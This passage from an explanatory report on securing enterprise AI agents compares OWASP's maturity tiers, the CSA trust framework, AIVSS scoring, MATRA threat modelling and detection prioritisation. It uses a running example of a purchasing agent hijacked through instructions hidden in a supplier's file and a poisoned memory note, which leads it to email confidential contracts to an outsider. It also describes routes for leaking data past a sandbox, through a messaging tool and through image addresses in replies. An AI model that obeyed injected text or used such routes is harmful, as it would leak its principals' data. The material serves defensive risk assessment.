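The purchasing agent had all three. Without contracts it couldn't prepare renewals, and without suppliers' emails it would be nearly useless, so external communication is the easiest to give up. The agent could write drafts for an employee to send. A less strict option would be to let it email only the addresses already in the supplier database, which would have stopped this leak but not one to a supplier's hijacked mailbox.

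A company could misapply the rule by checking each session separately. When the employee asked for contract renewals, the agent could reach private data and send email, but nobody had given it a supplier's document for weeks, so it would have appeared to have only two of the three properties. However, its memory still contained untrusted content. Any agent that stores notes from outside documents should therefore count as exposed to untrusted content in every later session.

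Cutting an agent's permissions lowers its risk but usually doesn't change the colour of its cell in OWASP's matrix. The tiers mostly describe how an organisation builds or acquires an agent, so a custom agent that can no longer send email is still in AT5. Removing the ability to run code, however, could take an agent out of AT4. An organisation that used only the colours would usually see no benefit from cutting permissions, the cheaper remedy, so it should record the agent's permissions next to its tier.

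Withdrawing a permission is usually the better place to start, because a company can do it today and build the missing controls later. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises the six-agency guidance as also advising a cautious start, with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data and the assumption that agents will behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature. But restrictions also have a drawback, because employees who find the approved agent useless may well turn to an unapproved one. John Sotiropoulos of OWASP regards "people hiding and not doing AI" as a vulnerability in itself.

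### Autonomy that an agent earns

OWASP's matrix is organized by kind of agent, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) bases autonomy on the agent's track record. Every agent begins with read-only access and gains autonomy in steps, at levels named after human job titles.

| Level | What the agent may do | What humans do | Some conditions for promotion to this level |
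|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read, analyse and report | Oversee it continuously | None, as agents start here |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out after approval | Approve every action | Two weeks as an Intern; a vulnerability assessment |
| Senior | Carry out approved types of action within limits | Receive a notification afterwards | Four weeks as a Junior; accuracy above 95%; a penetration test |
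| Principal | Act on its own within a domain | Provide strategic oversight | Eight weeks as a Senior; accuracy above 99%; adversarial testing; a risk committee's approval |

An agent must pass five gates for each promotion: performance, security validation, business value, the incident record and sign-off by the people responsible. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

In the Alliance's example, a healthcare IT team adopted the framework after a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges. The team's agent spent two weeks only observing and summarising, then moved up to proposing fixes for human approval. Staff accepted more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The team also gained a clear owner for the agent and a log of every recommendation.

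The purchasing agent's level on this scale depends on the task. It acts as a Junior with payments, which it prepares and a human approves, but as a Principal with email, where nobody is notified of what it does. The company gave it that freedom with email on its first day, without any of the gates, which is the mistake the framework should prevent.

The gates are weaker against attackers than against ordinary errors. An agent's record shows only how it handled the inputs it received, and most of those were probably benign. If every attack on an agent succeeded, and attacks arrived at random about once a year, the agent would still have an 86% chance of completing eight weeks without an incident (e^(−8/52) ≈ 0.86). Even a successful attack may not appear in the record in time, because a false note can stay unused in the agent's memory until after the agent is promoted.

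The Alliance also measures a Junior's performance partly by how often humans accept its recommendations. But it names approval fatigue as one of the main risks at that level, and a tired reviewer who approves everything would give even a poor agent a perfect acceptance rate.

Testing with staged attacks would address both problems, but the framework requires it only for promotion to Principal. A Senior agent can already send messages and trigger other workflows without approval, so any agent that reads outsiders' text should be tested this way before promotion to Senior.

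An organisation still has to build controls for an agent with a good record. The Alliance expects Principals to have continuous behavioural monitoring, real-time anomaly scoring and complete audit trails, which resembles OWASP's Level 3. The Alliance estimates that setting up this technology takes 8 to 12 weeks, compared with 2 or 3 weeks for Interns and Juniors. The two approaches are therefore compatible, and a company can use OWASP's matrix to decide how much governance an agent needs and the Alliance's gates to decide when to give it more freedom.

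#### Setting autonomy for each action

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) grades kinds of action rather than whole agents, which avoids the problem of one agent having two levels. The more harm a mistake would do, and the harder it would be to undo, the less autonomy the action should get. For example, an agent that removes phishing messages can safely read every mailbox, but a wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. Zeltser designed the method for security teams but considers it suitable for any agent, including one that pays invoices.

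Each workflow has a row that records how much autonomy the agent has for each kind of action, who is accountable, when a human can approve or reverse an action, the remaining risk, the events that reopen the decision, and an expiry date. For the purchasing agent, the company could allow contract look-ups without approval, require approval for emails to new addresses, and name the head of purchasing as accountable. A new MCP server would be an obvious event to list for reopening the decision. Had it been listed, connecting the freight firm's server would have prompted a review, and the required maturity would not have risen unnoticed.

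Zeltser's table is more practical than OWASP's tiers or the Alliance's job titles for a company deciding what its own agent may do. It is less useful for comparing organisations, because it contains no common standard for how much autonomy an agent should have for a given action.

### Three cases that strain the matrix

Few companies have only one kind of agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents*, a survey report distributed by the vendor Zenity, most organisations use four or more agent platforms. Averaging the tiers would hide the most dangerous agent, and holding every chatbot to the standard of the most advanced agent would waste effort. OWASP's model avoids both problems by assessing each workflow separately, and Sotiropoulos advises organisations to find their most advanced agents and deal with the riskiest workloads first.

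Assessing agents separately can miss connections between them, though. Suppose a vendor's assistant in AT1 summarises suppliers' emails, and the purchasing agent reads the summaries. An attacker who steers the assistant can then influence the purchasing agent through those summaries. The assistant's workflow therefore needs the stricter level, even though the assistant can't send or pay anything.

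Shadow AI is a harder case because nobody can assess an agent they don't know about. In the same survey, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Only 37% of organisations have a policy to detect shadow AI, according to IBM data that OWASP's report uses and Help Net Security cites. In a SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of organisations said that even their use of generative AI for security tasks was informal, with no policy.

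Although AT0 is the lowest number on the adoption axis, an AT0 agent can be as powerful as one in a higher tier. An employee's unapproved coding agent, for example, may have the same privileges as an approved one in AT4. Good governance elsewhere doesn't help much, because dashboards and pause switches work only for agents connected to them. AT0 makes most sense as a temporary label, because once the company finds the agent, it can shut the agent down or move it to the tier that describes what it does.

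The most serious weakness is that neither axis accounts for the value of the data. A vendor's assistant with access to the chief executive's mailbox and one that can read only the canteen menu are both in AT1. The EchoLeak exploit took data from Microsoft's Copilot, which customers buy from a vendor. A company that relaxed its governance because an assistant was in a low tier would have been exposed to this kind of attack. The tier can set a minimum maturity level, but the company should raise that level for sensitive data. It may not be able to add controls inside a vendor's product, so it will often have to restrict what the assistant can read.

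### Who verified the level

In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme objects that OWASP's model does not record who checked an organisation's claims. Two companies may both place themselves at Level 3, one based on its own testers' findings and the other on an independent assessment with reproducible evidence. Both occupy the same cell, although a customer or regulator would treat them very differently.

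The objection is right, and it applies to the colours as well as the levels. If the purchasing company overrates its governance by one level, a red cell can turn yellow or green, and the company will deploy an agent that an accurate rating would have ruled out. SANS and AgentStripes limit the credit given to claims without good evidence, but OWASP's levels, as described, have no such limit.

Saleme cites financial and IT auditing as a precedent. A SOC 2 Type I report describes how an organisation designed its controls, while a Type II report tests whether they operated over a period of time. A Type II report on the purchasing company could show that a finance employee approved every payment for six months. It would not show that the company should also have required approval for email, unless the auditors' criteria included that.

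The proposed third axis is the type of evidence. Saleme borrows five classes from a public evaluation of payment systems for agents:

- E1 is an observation from documents or static inspection.
- E2 is an observation of how the running system responds when a request arrives.
- E3 is an observation at settlement, when the transaction takes effect.
- E4 requires testers to replay an attack and check whether its effects persist.
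- E5 requires them to confirm that separate contexts stay isolated, using both positive and negative controls.

Each evidence class limits how strong a claim may be. If the purchasing agent's mail tool rejects a forbidden address, that is E2 evidence about the tool's response. To claim that contracts can't reach outsiders, the company would also have to check what leaves its mail server.

These classes describe how someone tested a control, not who tested it. A company's own staff might replay an attack, while an outside auditor might only read documents. Saleme partly addresses this by asking that outsiders be able to reproduce the tests, which makes the tester's identity less important. But outsiders can more easily reproduce tests of a public payment interface than of a private purchasing agent with confidential contracts in its memory.

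Saleme also expected the law to require evidence, because the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so buyers may have to ask for evidence themselves until then.

A short note next to each claimed level, such as "Level 2, self-assessed, documents only", would show how the level was assessed without adding a cumbersome third axis to the matrix. Companies could then pay for outside verification where a wrong level would turn a red cell green, and accept a self-assessment for a low-risk agent like an assistant that reads the canteen menu.

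## Rating the risk of an attack on an agent

A company needs to rate an agent's risk before it can decide how much governance the agent requires, and "risk" can mean three things. Severity is how bad a weakness is, such as the lack of any check on what the purchasing agent stores in memory. Attack risk combines how likely an attack is in one deployment with how much harm it would do there, for example if an outsider used that memory to steal this company's contracts. Action risk is the harm an agent's action could do if it were wrong, whether because of an attacker or an honest mistake. For example, the agent might email contracts to an outside address.

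These ratings can differ widely. A severe weakness poses little risk in an agent that only books meeting rooms, and sending contracts to a stranger is dangerous even if the agent has no known weakness. An entry in a company's risk register should therefore state which of the three it rates.

### Severity: OWASP's AIVSS

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need beforehand, and how badly the flaw can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database scores only a flaw's innate characteristics and leaves each organisation to work out how much the flaw matters to it.

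OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts CVSS to agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and Spektion, a security vendor, still listed it as the current version in mid-2026. AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary flaws. For example, a database flaw is worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

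The score takes two steps:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × M

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount that the agent's abilities add to the CVSS base score. It can only fill the gap between that score and 10. The other inputs are:

- F is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent. Each is 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is full.
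- T is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. Evidence grades can help an assessor choose.
- M is 1.00 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation, and 0.67 with strong mitigation that the organisation has tested.

Scores from 9.0 are Critical, from 7.0 High, from 4.0 Medium, and lower ones Low.

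#### A score for the purchasing agent

The table applies the ten factors to the purchasing agent.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting in production or critical systems without human sign-off | 1.0: it sends emails without approval |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems | 0.5: it reads records, sends mail and prepares payments |
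| Language | Natural-language text directly drives planning and tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | A broad range of data drives the agent's own decisions | 1.0: it uses emails, contracts, payment records and notes |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely and has weak limits | 1.0: nothing limits its recipients or its notes |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why the agent acted | 0.5: the logs show its actions but not its reasons |
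| Persistence | Long-term memory lasts across sessions | 1.0 |
| Identity | The agent can take on other roles as it runs | 0.0: it has one fixed account |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0: it works alone |
| Self-modification | The agent can change its tools or write and run code | 0.5: its notes shape its later input, but it can't change its tools |

The factors add up to 6.5. T is 0.97, OWASP's default, because people have demonstrated memory poisoning on a real product. M is 1.00 because the finance employee's approval of payments does not protect email.

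The calculation also needs a CVSS base score. An assessor would normally work one out with the official calculator, but 8.7 can serve as a stand-in. OWASP gives that score to an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. The attacker in OWASP's example needs an ordinary user account, while the purchasing agent's attacker needs only a supplier's email, which is a reason to score the purchasing case higher. A reason to score it lower is that the purchasing company lost only confidentiality, while OWASP's example also includes serious damage to integrity and availability.

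AARS = (10 − 8.7) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.82

AIVSS = (8.7 + 0.82) × 1.00 = 9.52, which rounds to 9.5, or Critical.

The stand-in base score affects the result more than any of the factors. OWASP gives a base score of 5.8 to an example in which a privileged employee poisons an agent's database. Using 5.8 for the purchasing agent would give a score of 8.4, which is High. Treating the attack as purely theoretical would lower the original score only to 9.1. Requiring approval for outgoing email would lower M to 0.83 and the original score to 7.9. If tests then showed that staff could reliably enforce the rule, the score would fall to 6.4, which is Medium.

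#### How well AIVSS separates weaknesses

The ten factors have little effect when the base score is high. At 8.7 they can add at most 1.3 points, so a harmless agent and a very powerful one get similar scores. They have much more effect when the base score is low. In OWASP's example of an attacker who gradually shifts an assistant's goals, they raise the score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP concludes from such cases that if most of the score comes from the agent's abilities, the company should restrict those abilities rather than concentrate on patching the flaw.

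OWASP also warns that the scores are ordinal. They rank weaknesses, but a move from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as a move from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells assessors to treat all findings in the same band as equal and not to average scores.

This advice gives a team little basis for ranking its findings. OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks for agents, a separate list from its Top 10. The CVSS base scores of these examples range from Low to Critical, with three rated Critical. After the adjustment, seven are Critical and three are High, so a team with these ten findings would have seven tied for top priority. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so ordinary findings may spread out more, but the formula can only raise unmitigated scores.

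An AIVSS score partly reflects the deployment, because it depends on the agent's tools, memory and safeguards. It doesn't take into account who would want this company's contracts or how much losing them would harm the company.

### Attack risk: MATRA

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, start from what the organisation could lose. Their threat modelling method for agents has four steps:

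1. The analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and where it crosses a trust boundary. They use it to list the assets, such as databases, credentials and messaging accounts.
2. They ask the people responsible for the business how bad it would be if a particular attacker, or an accident, compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The answers are Low, Moderate or High. Each serious combination becomes an impact scenario, such as "an outsider obtains the supplier contracts".
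3. They build an attack tree for each scenario. Beneath the scenario are the objectives an attacker must achieve, then techniques for achieving each objective, and finally the concrete routes through this particular system. Lists such as OWASP's, ATLAS and Cisco's supply the techniques.
4. They rate the likelihood of each route, combine the ratings up the tree, and look up the risk in a table.

Analysts use a lookup table to combine two judgements into the likelihood of a route. "Capability fit" compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires, and "residual success likelihood" is the chance that the route works despite existing controls. For accidents, analysts replace capability fit with the chance that the error occurs.

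An attacker will probably take the easiest route to each objective, so each objective gets the likelihood rating of its most likely route. But the attacker has to achieve every objective, so the scenario gets the rating of its least likely objective. The final table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
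| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

Suppose the purchasing company rates the loss of its contracts as High impact and expects a moderately skilled attacker. The attacker has to manipulate the agent and then get the records out. Moderate skill is enough to do the first by hiding text in a supplier's file and the second by having the agent email a stranger. No control blocks either method, so both objectives have a High likelihood and the risk is 9.

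If the company then allowed the agent to email only known suppliers, the chance of getting the records out by email would fall to Low. But the overall risk would fall only to 6, because MATRA's lookup table gives a Moderate likelihood to any route well within the attacker's ability, even if the attempt will probably fail. For the rating to fall to 3, the analysts would have to decide that getting around the restriction takes a high level of skill. They should write down their reasons, because that one judgement would halve the rating.

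#### OpenClaw with and without controls

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated MATRA on OpenClaw. They modelled a solo developer who runs an online booking platform and uses the agent for daily tasks and customer support emails. The agent can run commands on the developer's computer, query the live database and send messages. The analysts identified seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them with High impact. They rated three scenarios in detail.

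| Scenario | Cause | Risk by default | Risk with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | A customer hides instructions in a support email | 9 | 9 with a sandbox; 3 after adding an email allow-list and cleaning the agent's output |
| The booking platform stops working | A competitor gets the agent to run an enormous database query | 9 | 3 with limits on queries |
| Booking records become corrupted | The agent writes a faulty database command by mistake | 6 | 3 with read-only access to the database |

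The sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, stops the agent from sending data out through a command, but two easy routes remain. OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also put data into the web address of an image in its chat reply, and the attacker receives the data when the chat program automatically fetches the image. The rating therefore stays at 9 until the developer restricts who the agent can email and removes such addresses from its replies.

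The analysts left the likelihood of a successful injection at High throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails. All the improvement comes from limiting what the agent can do after an injection succeeds, in line with David C's advice to rely on fixed limits outside the model.

The agent can corrupt the records even without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent omits "unpaid" from its database command, so it cancels paid bookings as well. Read-only access would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid ones. MATRA has no rating for lost usefulness, so a company must weigh that separately. Asking a person to confirm the change, which Van hamme and colleagues also suggest, seems the better control for this task.

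The fall from 9 to 3 is a change in expert ratings, not a measured drop in successful attacks. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods are based on judgement and suggest using test results or operating logs to improve them.

#### An earlier scheme: ATFAA

*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) presents a framework, ATFAA, that rates nine threats to agents in companies in general by likelihood, impact and detection difficulty. It rates knowledge or memory poisoning as High in likelihood, Severe in impact and Extreme in detection difficulty. The impact could become Critical if false beliefs reinforce themselves. The purchasing company's experience fits all three ratings.

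The ratings are less useful for choosing between threats. Seven of the nine threats have a likelihood of High or Very High, and none is Low. The framework's likelihood scale doesn't include "Very High", and its detection difficulty scale doesn't include "Severe", the rating given to one threat. Seven researchers and practitioners reviewed the framework, but Narajala and Narayan describe their work as mainly theoretical. They also weren't rating a specific deployment, so they couldn't consider whether an agent has a long-term memory to poison. MATRA would leave memory poisoning out of the attack tree for an agent without long-term memory.

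### Action risk: the seven factors in AI-ZTMM

AI-ZTMM, Mok and colleagues' maturity model for agents, includes a method for rating the risk of individual actions. An assessor rates seven factors as High, Moderate or Low according to how much each adds to the risk. A High rating for reversibility therefore means the action is hard to undo.

The table gives the criteria for a High rating and two sets of ratings. Mok and colleagues work through the valve example, in which an agent in a process plant issues a command to close a coolant valve. The email column applies the criteria to the purchasing agent's final step.

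| Factor | High means | Closing the coolant valve | Emailing contracts to an unknown address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the result | High | High |
| Real-time impact | Something outside changes within seconds | High | High |
| Data sensitivity | Personal, credential or regulated data | Moderate | Moderate |
| External communication | Data or commands go to an uncontrolled destination | Low | High |
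| Privilege level | Administrative or policy-changing rights | Moderate | Moderate |
| Autonomy level | No human confirms the action | High | High |
| Impact scope | The organisation, its customers or critical systems | High | Moderate |

The first column of ratings shows that assessors should consider an action's consequences, not just the command. An operator can easily reopen the valve, but the heat damage is permanent if the coolant stops for too long. The contracts get a Moderate rating for sensitivity because they are internal business data. If the payment records contained personal data, that rating would be High.

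An action a is high-risk if at least two factors are High. An organisation can also define critical conditions, Esc(a), that make an action high-risk when only one factor is High. If n(a) is the number of High ratings, the rule is

HighRisk(a) ⇔ n(a) ≥ 2 or Esc(a).

The result then determines what the agent may do:

- Prohibited, if a law, safety requirement or company policy forbids the action, if it lacks a mandatory authorisation, or if it is high-risk and no available control could make the remaining risk acceptable.
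- Conditional, if it is high-risk but controls could make the remaining risk acceptable.
- Permitted, in all other cases.

The valve command has four High ratings, so it is high-risk. No rule forbids it outright, and Mok and colleagues judge that prior human approval and checks on the command could reduce the risk enough. The command is therefore Conditional.

The purchasing agent's email also has four High ratings. No company policy prohibited it, and human approval could have made it acceptable, so it is Conditional as well. But the company let the agent send email as if it were Permitted. The classification depends on whether suitable controls are feasible, not whether they exist, and here the company still has to add them.

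A recipient allow-list would reduce the attack risk under MATRA from 9 to 6. In AIVSS, it would count as partial mitigation until the company tested it, lowering the score from 9.5 to 7.9. In the action rating, external communication would drop from High to Moderate, but the email would still have three High ratings and remain Conditional.

#### How much the rule catches

Seven factors, each with three possible ratings, give 3⁷ = 2,187 profiles. Of these, 2⁷ = 128 have no High rating, and 7 × 2⁶ = 448 have exactly one. The remaining 1,611, or about 74%, have at least two and count as high-risk even before any special conditions apply. If the rule required three High ratings, the share would be about 43%.

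The share of an agent's real actions that are high-risk could be much lower or higher than 74%, depending on the agent, because the profiles are not equally common. A purchasing agent may look up hundreds of contracts for every payment it prepares, and a look-up is read-only, stays inside the company and changes nothing. Some ratings also tend to occur together.

The rule can still apply to routine work. When the agent emails a known supplier about a delivery date, nobody confirms the message and it arrives within seconds, so an assessor who reads the criteria literally would give it two High ratings. Requiring approval for every such message would risk approval fatigue. Mok and colleagues describe the threshold as an operational rule that they refined with experts, not a value from the literature, so a company has good reason to test it on a week of its own agent's actions before adopting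 it.

### Objections to multiplying and averaging

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that tables that rate risks by likelihood and impact can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, especially when the more likely events do less harm.

MATRA's table can give a lower rating to an attack with a higher expected loss. Suppose a company defines a Low likelihood as below 10% a year, a High likelihood as above 50%, and a High impact as any loss over $1 million. An attack with a 9% chance of causing a $20 million loss has a Low likelihood and a High impact, so its rating is 3. Another attack has a 60% chance of causing a $500,000 loss, which the company considers a Moderate impact, so its rating is 6. The first attack's expected loss is $1.8 million, six times the second's $300,000. The error arises because a $20 million loss is in the same impact band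 as a $2 million loss.

Averaging ordinal ratings has a different problem, which is that the result depends on the number assigned to each rating. AIVSS averages too, despite OWASP's warning about its final scores. F / 10 is the mean of ten ordinal ratings, and the value of 0.5 for "partial" is a convention. Changing it can reverse the order of two agents. An agent with ten partial characteristics has a sum of 5, while one with four full characteristics and no others has a sum of 4. If "partial" were worth 0.3, the first sum would be 3 and the second would still be 4, so the order would reverse even though neither agent's description had changed.

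Averaging can also understate the risk from a dangerous combination of characteristics. The purchasing agent's autonomy and long-term memory were enough for this attack, but its score is lower because it gets no points for identity or cooperation with other agents, neither of which would have made the attack easier.

Defenders of such methods can reply that precise numbers would often be invented. Nobody knows how often attackers target purchasing agents, so an estimate of 9% might be no better than the word "Low", though it would look more reliable. Van hamme and colleagues argue that their coarse scales limit subjectivity because a reviewer can inspect the rating at each point in the tree. Their rule of taking the highest or lowest rating also avoids part of the problem, since it depends only on the order of the ratings, not the distances between them.

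That rule ignores the number of routes, however. If an attacker has five independent routes and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 83%, but MATRA would rate the objective as if there were only one route. Van hamme and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend a second look at the full set of routes, but they don't provide a formula for combining them.

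The reply justifies coarse ratings for a first sort, but not for deciding between two expensive projects. A company can estimate rough ranges for the probability and loss of each of the few risks that compete for the same budget. Even wide ranges would reveal the error in the example above. MATRA allows this, since analysts can replace its ratings with a fully quantitative assessment.

### Objections to leaving the ratings separate

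Mok and colleagues avoid a total score because each factor's importance varies between organisations and a total can hide a dangerous combination. An irreversible action with administrator rights should not look safe merely because it involves no sensitive data.

But counting High ratings is itself a simple way of combining them. It gives all seven factors the same weight and treats Moderate and Low ratings the same. An action with seven Moderate ratings is Permitted unless something else forbids it, while one with two High and five Low ratings needs controls. The special conditions don't change this, because they apply only to actions with one High rating. A company could add its own rule for actions with many Moderate ratings.

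Without a total, a company also can't rank its high-risk actions. It can call one action worse than another only if the first rates at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one. Neither the coolant valve nor the email is worse by that test, because the valve has the wider impact and the email has the more dangerous destination. Someone has to decide which factor matters more, and two managers may decide differently.

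The best reply is that the method doesn't need a ranking, because a company has to decide whether an agent may perform an action freely, under conditions or not at all, and it can give the same answer for the valve and the email. A numerical ranking would be more useful for allocating a limited budget. OWASP is developing an intermediate approach that uses decision trees to turn facts about a weakness and its context into a recommended response. It intends to use the trees alongside AIVSS scores.

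### What adaptive attackers do to likelihood

Likelihood estimates work better for events such as hardware failures than for attacks, because attackers react to the defences. The OpenClaw sandbox made one route much harder, but an attacker could switch to email or an image address, so the likelihood of a leak stayed the same. An analyst who lowered the rating in proportion to the number of blocked routes would have badly underestimated the risk.

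Attackers can also try again. If a filter lets through 1% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 200, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer emails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), cited by Van hamme and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection.

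A likelihood rating can become outdated quickly. OWASP's multiplier for a published exploit is almost as high as its multiplier for active attacks, because anyone can copy an injection written in ordinary language and attackers can use agents to turn a description into a working exploit. In OWASP's goal manipulation example, the score rises from 4.7 (Medium) to 7.1 (High) when a theoretical weakness becomes a published exploit, even if the company's agent hasn't changed.

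Analysts should therefore assume that the attacker knows about the control and can try repeatedly, and they should date each rating. They should also reassess likelihood after adding a control, since the easiest route of attack may have changed. Action ratings are less sensitive to these changes because they include no estimate of what attackers will do. They need revision when the agent's permissions, data or oversight change, which the company can observe directly. A company with little information about attackers can still decide which of its agent's actions need approval.

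## Deciding which attacks to detect first

Now that the purchasing company has rated its risks, it should prioritize detection by how much harm an alert would prevent. Working down the list from the highest-rated attack would be a mistake, because a risk rating reflects how much harm an attack could do. A very damaging attack can be a poor candidate for detection if it looks like ordinary work in the logs, if the harm is complete before anyone reads the alert, if an existing control already stops most attempts, or if the rule raises so many false alarms that the staff stop reading them.

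### What an alert is worth

A rough formula for the yearly value of a new detection rule is

V = N × L × d × s − C.

N is the number of attacks a year that get past the company's preventive controls, L is the loss from each, and d is the added share of these attacks that the rule catches. When the rule catches an attack, the company averts a share s of the loss. C is the rule's yearly cost, including staff time spent on false alarms. A risk ranking uses only N and L.

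The following figures are invented.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 2 | 12 |
| Loss per attack | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $1,000,000 | $240,000 |
| Additional attacks caught | 20% | 80% |
| Loss averted when caught | 50% | 90% |
| Savings a year, before costs | $100,000 | $172,800 |

If the two rules cost the same, the rule for B should come first, although A's expected loss is more than four times as large. Prevention may be a better way to deal with A, because a control that stopped one of its two yearly attacks would save $500,000, five times as much as the detection rule.

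False alarms can reverse the order. If the rule for B raises ten a day and each takes $20 of an analyst's time, they cost $73,000 a year. The rule then saves $99,800, slightly less than a rule for A that raises none. Better prevention can also reverse the order. If a new control stops nine of the twelve B attacks, the rule for B saves only $43,200.

Nobody has precise figures like these for attacks on agents, but rough ranges are often enough to show which factor decides the result. The formula also counts a dollar lost in a disaster the same as any other dollar, so a small company that could not survive a $500,000 loss has good reason to put A first anyway.

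Published methods often use only the first two factors. An optional version of *ISADM* (2025), a threat modelling method, multiplies a technique's frequency by its impact and keeps the techniques that score above a cut-off. In its Equifax example, this kept stolen accounts and data theft but dropped simple denial of service. The score is a sensible way to choose which techniques to defend against, but it doesn't reflect whether an alert would help.

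### Whether the attack shows, and how soon

An attack can leave complete records and still be hard to recognise. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls an ATT&CK technique "ambiguous" if the data it typically leaves isn't enough to tell whether the intent was malicious. Every step of the purchasing attack fits this description.

For such techniques, they look for the minimum telemetry, the smallest set of log sources and fields that still supports a good detection. They compare sources on six metrics: fidelity, noise and timeliness, which describe the source itself, and robustness, coverage and context, which depend on the technique. Context measures how much the source helps to reveal intent. They leave cost out of the score because it differs from team to team. They developed the method for conventional attacks, but the six metrics aren't specific to those attacks.

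By these metrics, the mail server's log is the best first source for the purchasing agent. It records every recipient within seconds and produces little noise, but gives no context. The tool-call log shows that the agent had just looked up a large number of contracts. Only a log of memory writes that records the source of each note can connect the recipient's address to a supplier's file.

The six government agencies go much further in their guidance. According to TechInformed, they tell operators to monitor user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log changes in identity and privileges. An investigator would want all of this after an incident. A company with one part-time analyst should begin with the fields its first few detection rules use, because collecting data doesn't by itself produce useful alerts.

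The purchasing attack also shows why timing matters. The false note sat in memory for three weeks, so a weekly review of new notes would have given the company at least two chances to remove it. Once the agent sent the email, the company had only seconds to stop it. An alert about the note could have prevented the whole loss, but an alert after delivery would have prevented almost none of it, because the recipient already had the contracts. The value of a late alert depends on what was lost. If an attacker steals a password, the company can still limit the damage hours later by changing it.

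Detecting payment fraud is a lower priority because a finance employee already has to approve payments, so a detection rule helps only when that employee misses a fraudulent one.

### Ten malicious calls in a million

False alarms are a bigger problem than a detector's accuracy suggests, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls in a month, ten of them malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

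- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

If ten in a million calls are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,000 false alerts and fewer than ten true ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, although the detector is right about 99.9% of all calls. Reviewing the false alerts at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for a full-time analyst. Catching every malicious call would add only half a true alert on average. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless calls.

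Axelsson made this argument about conventional networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. False alarms therefore raise C in the formula and also lower d, because staff who no longer trust the alerts will overlook the real ones.

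Published tests of detectors for agents tend to hide how many false alerts the detectors raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then measured a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 when 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, and it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) If half of the sessions had been attacks, about 80% of the detector's alerts would have been true at the same error rates.

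The purchasing company's attack rate is probably even lower than 2%. Abbasi and colleagues went no lower than 1% because their test data did not allow it. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious also moved the proportion of true alerts between 3.9% and 11.7%.

A detector can also stop working when the agent changes. The researchers trained several detectors on one benchmark, and none did better than chance on another. When more than about half of the tool calls used tools absent from the training data, the ranking of the detectors reversed, although a change in training largely removed this effect. A company that connects its agent to a new MCP server should therefore retest its detector.

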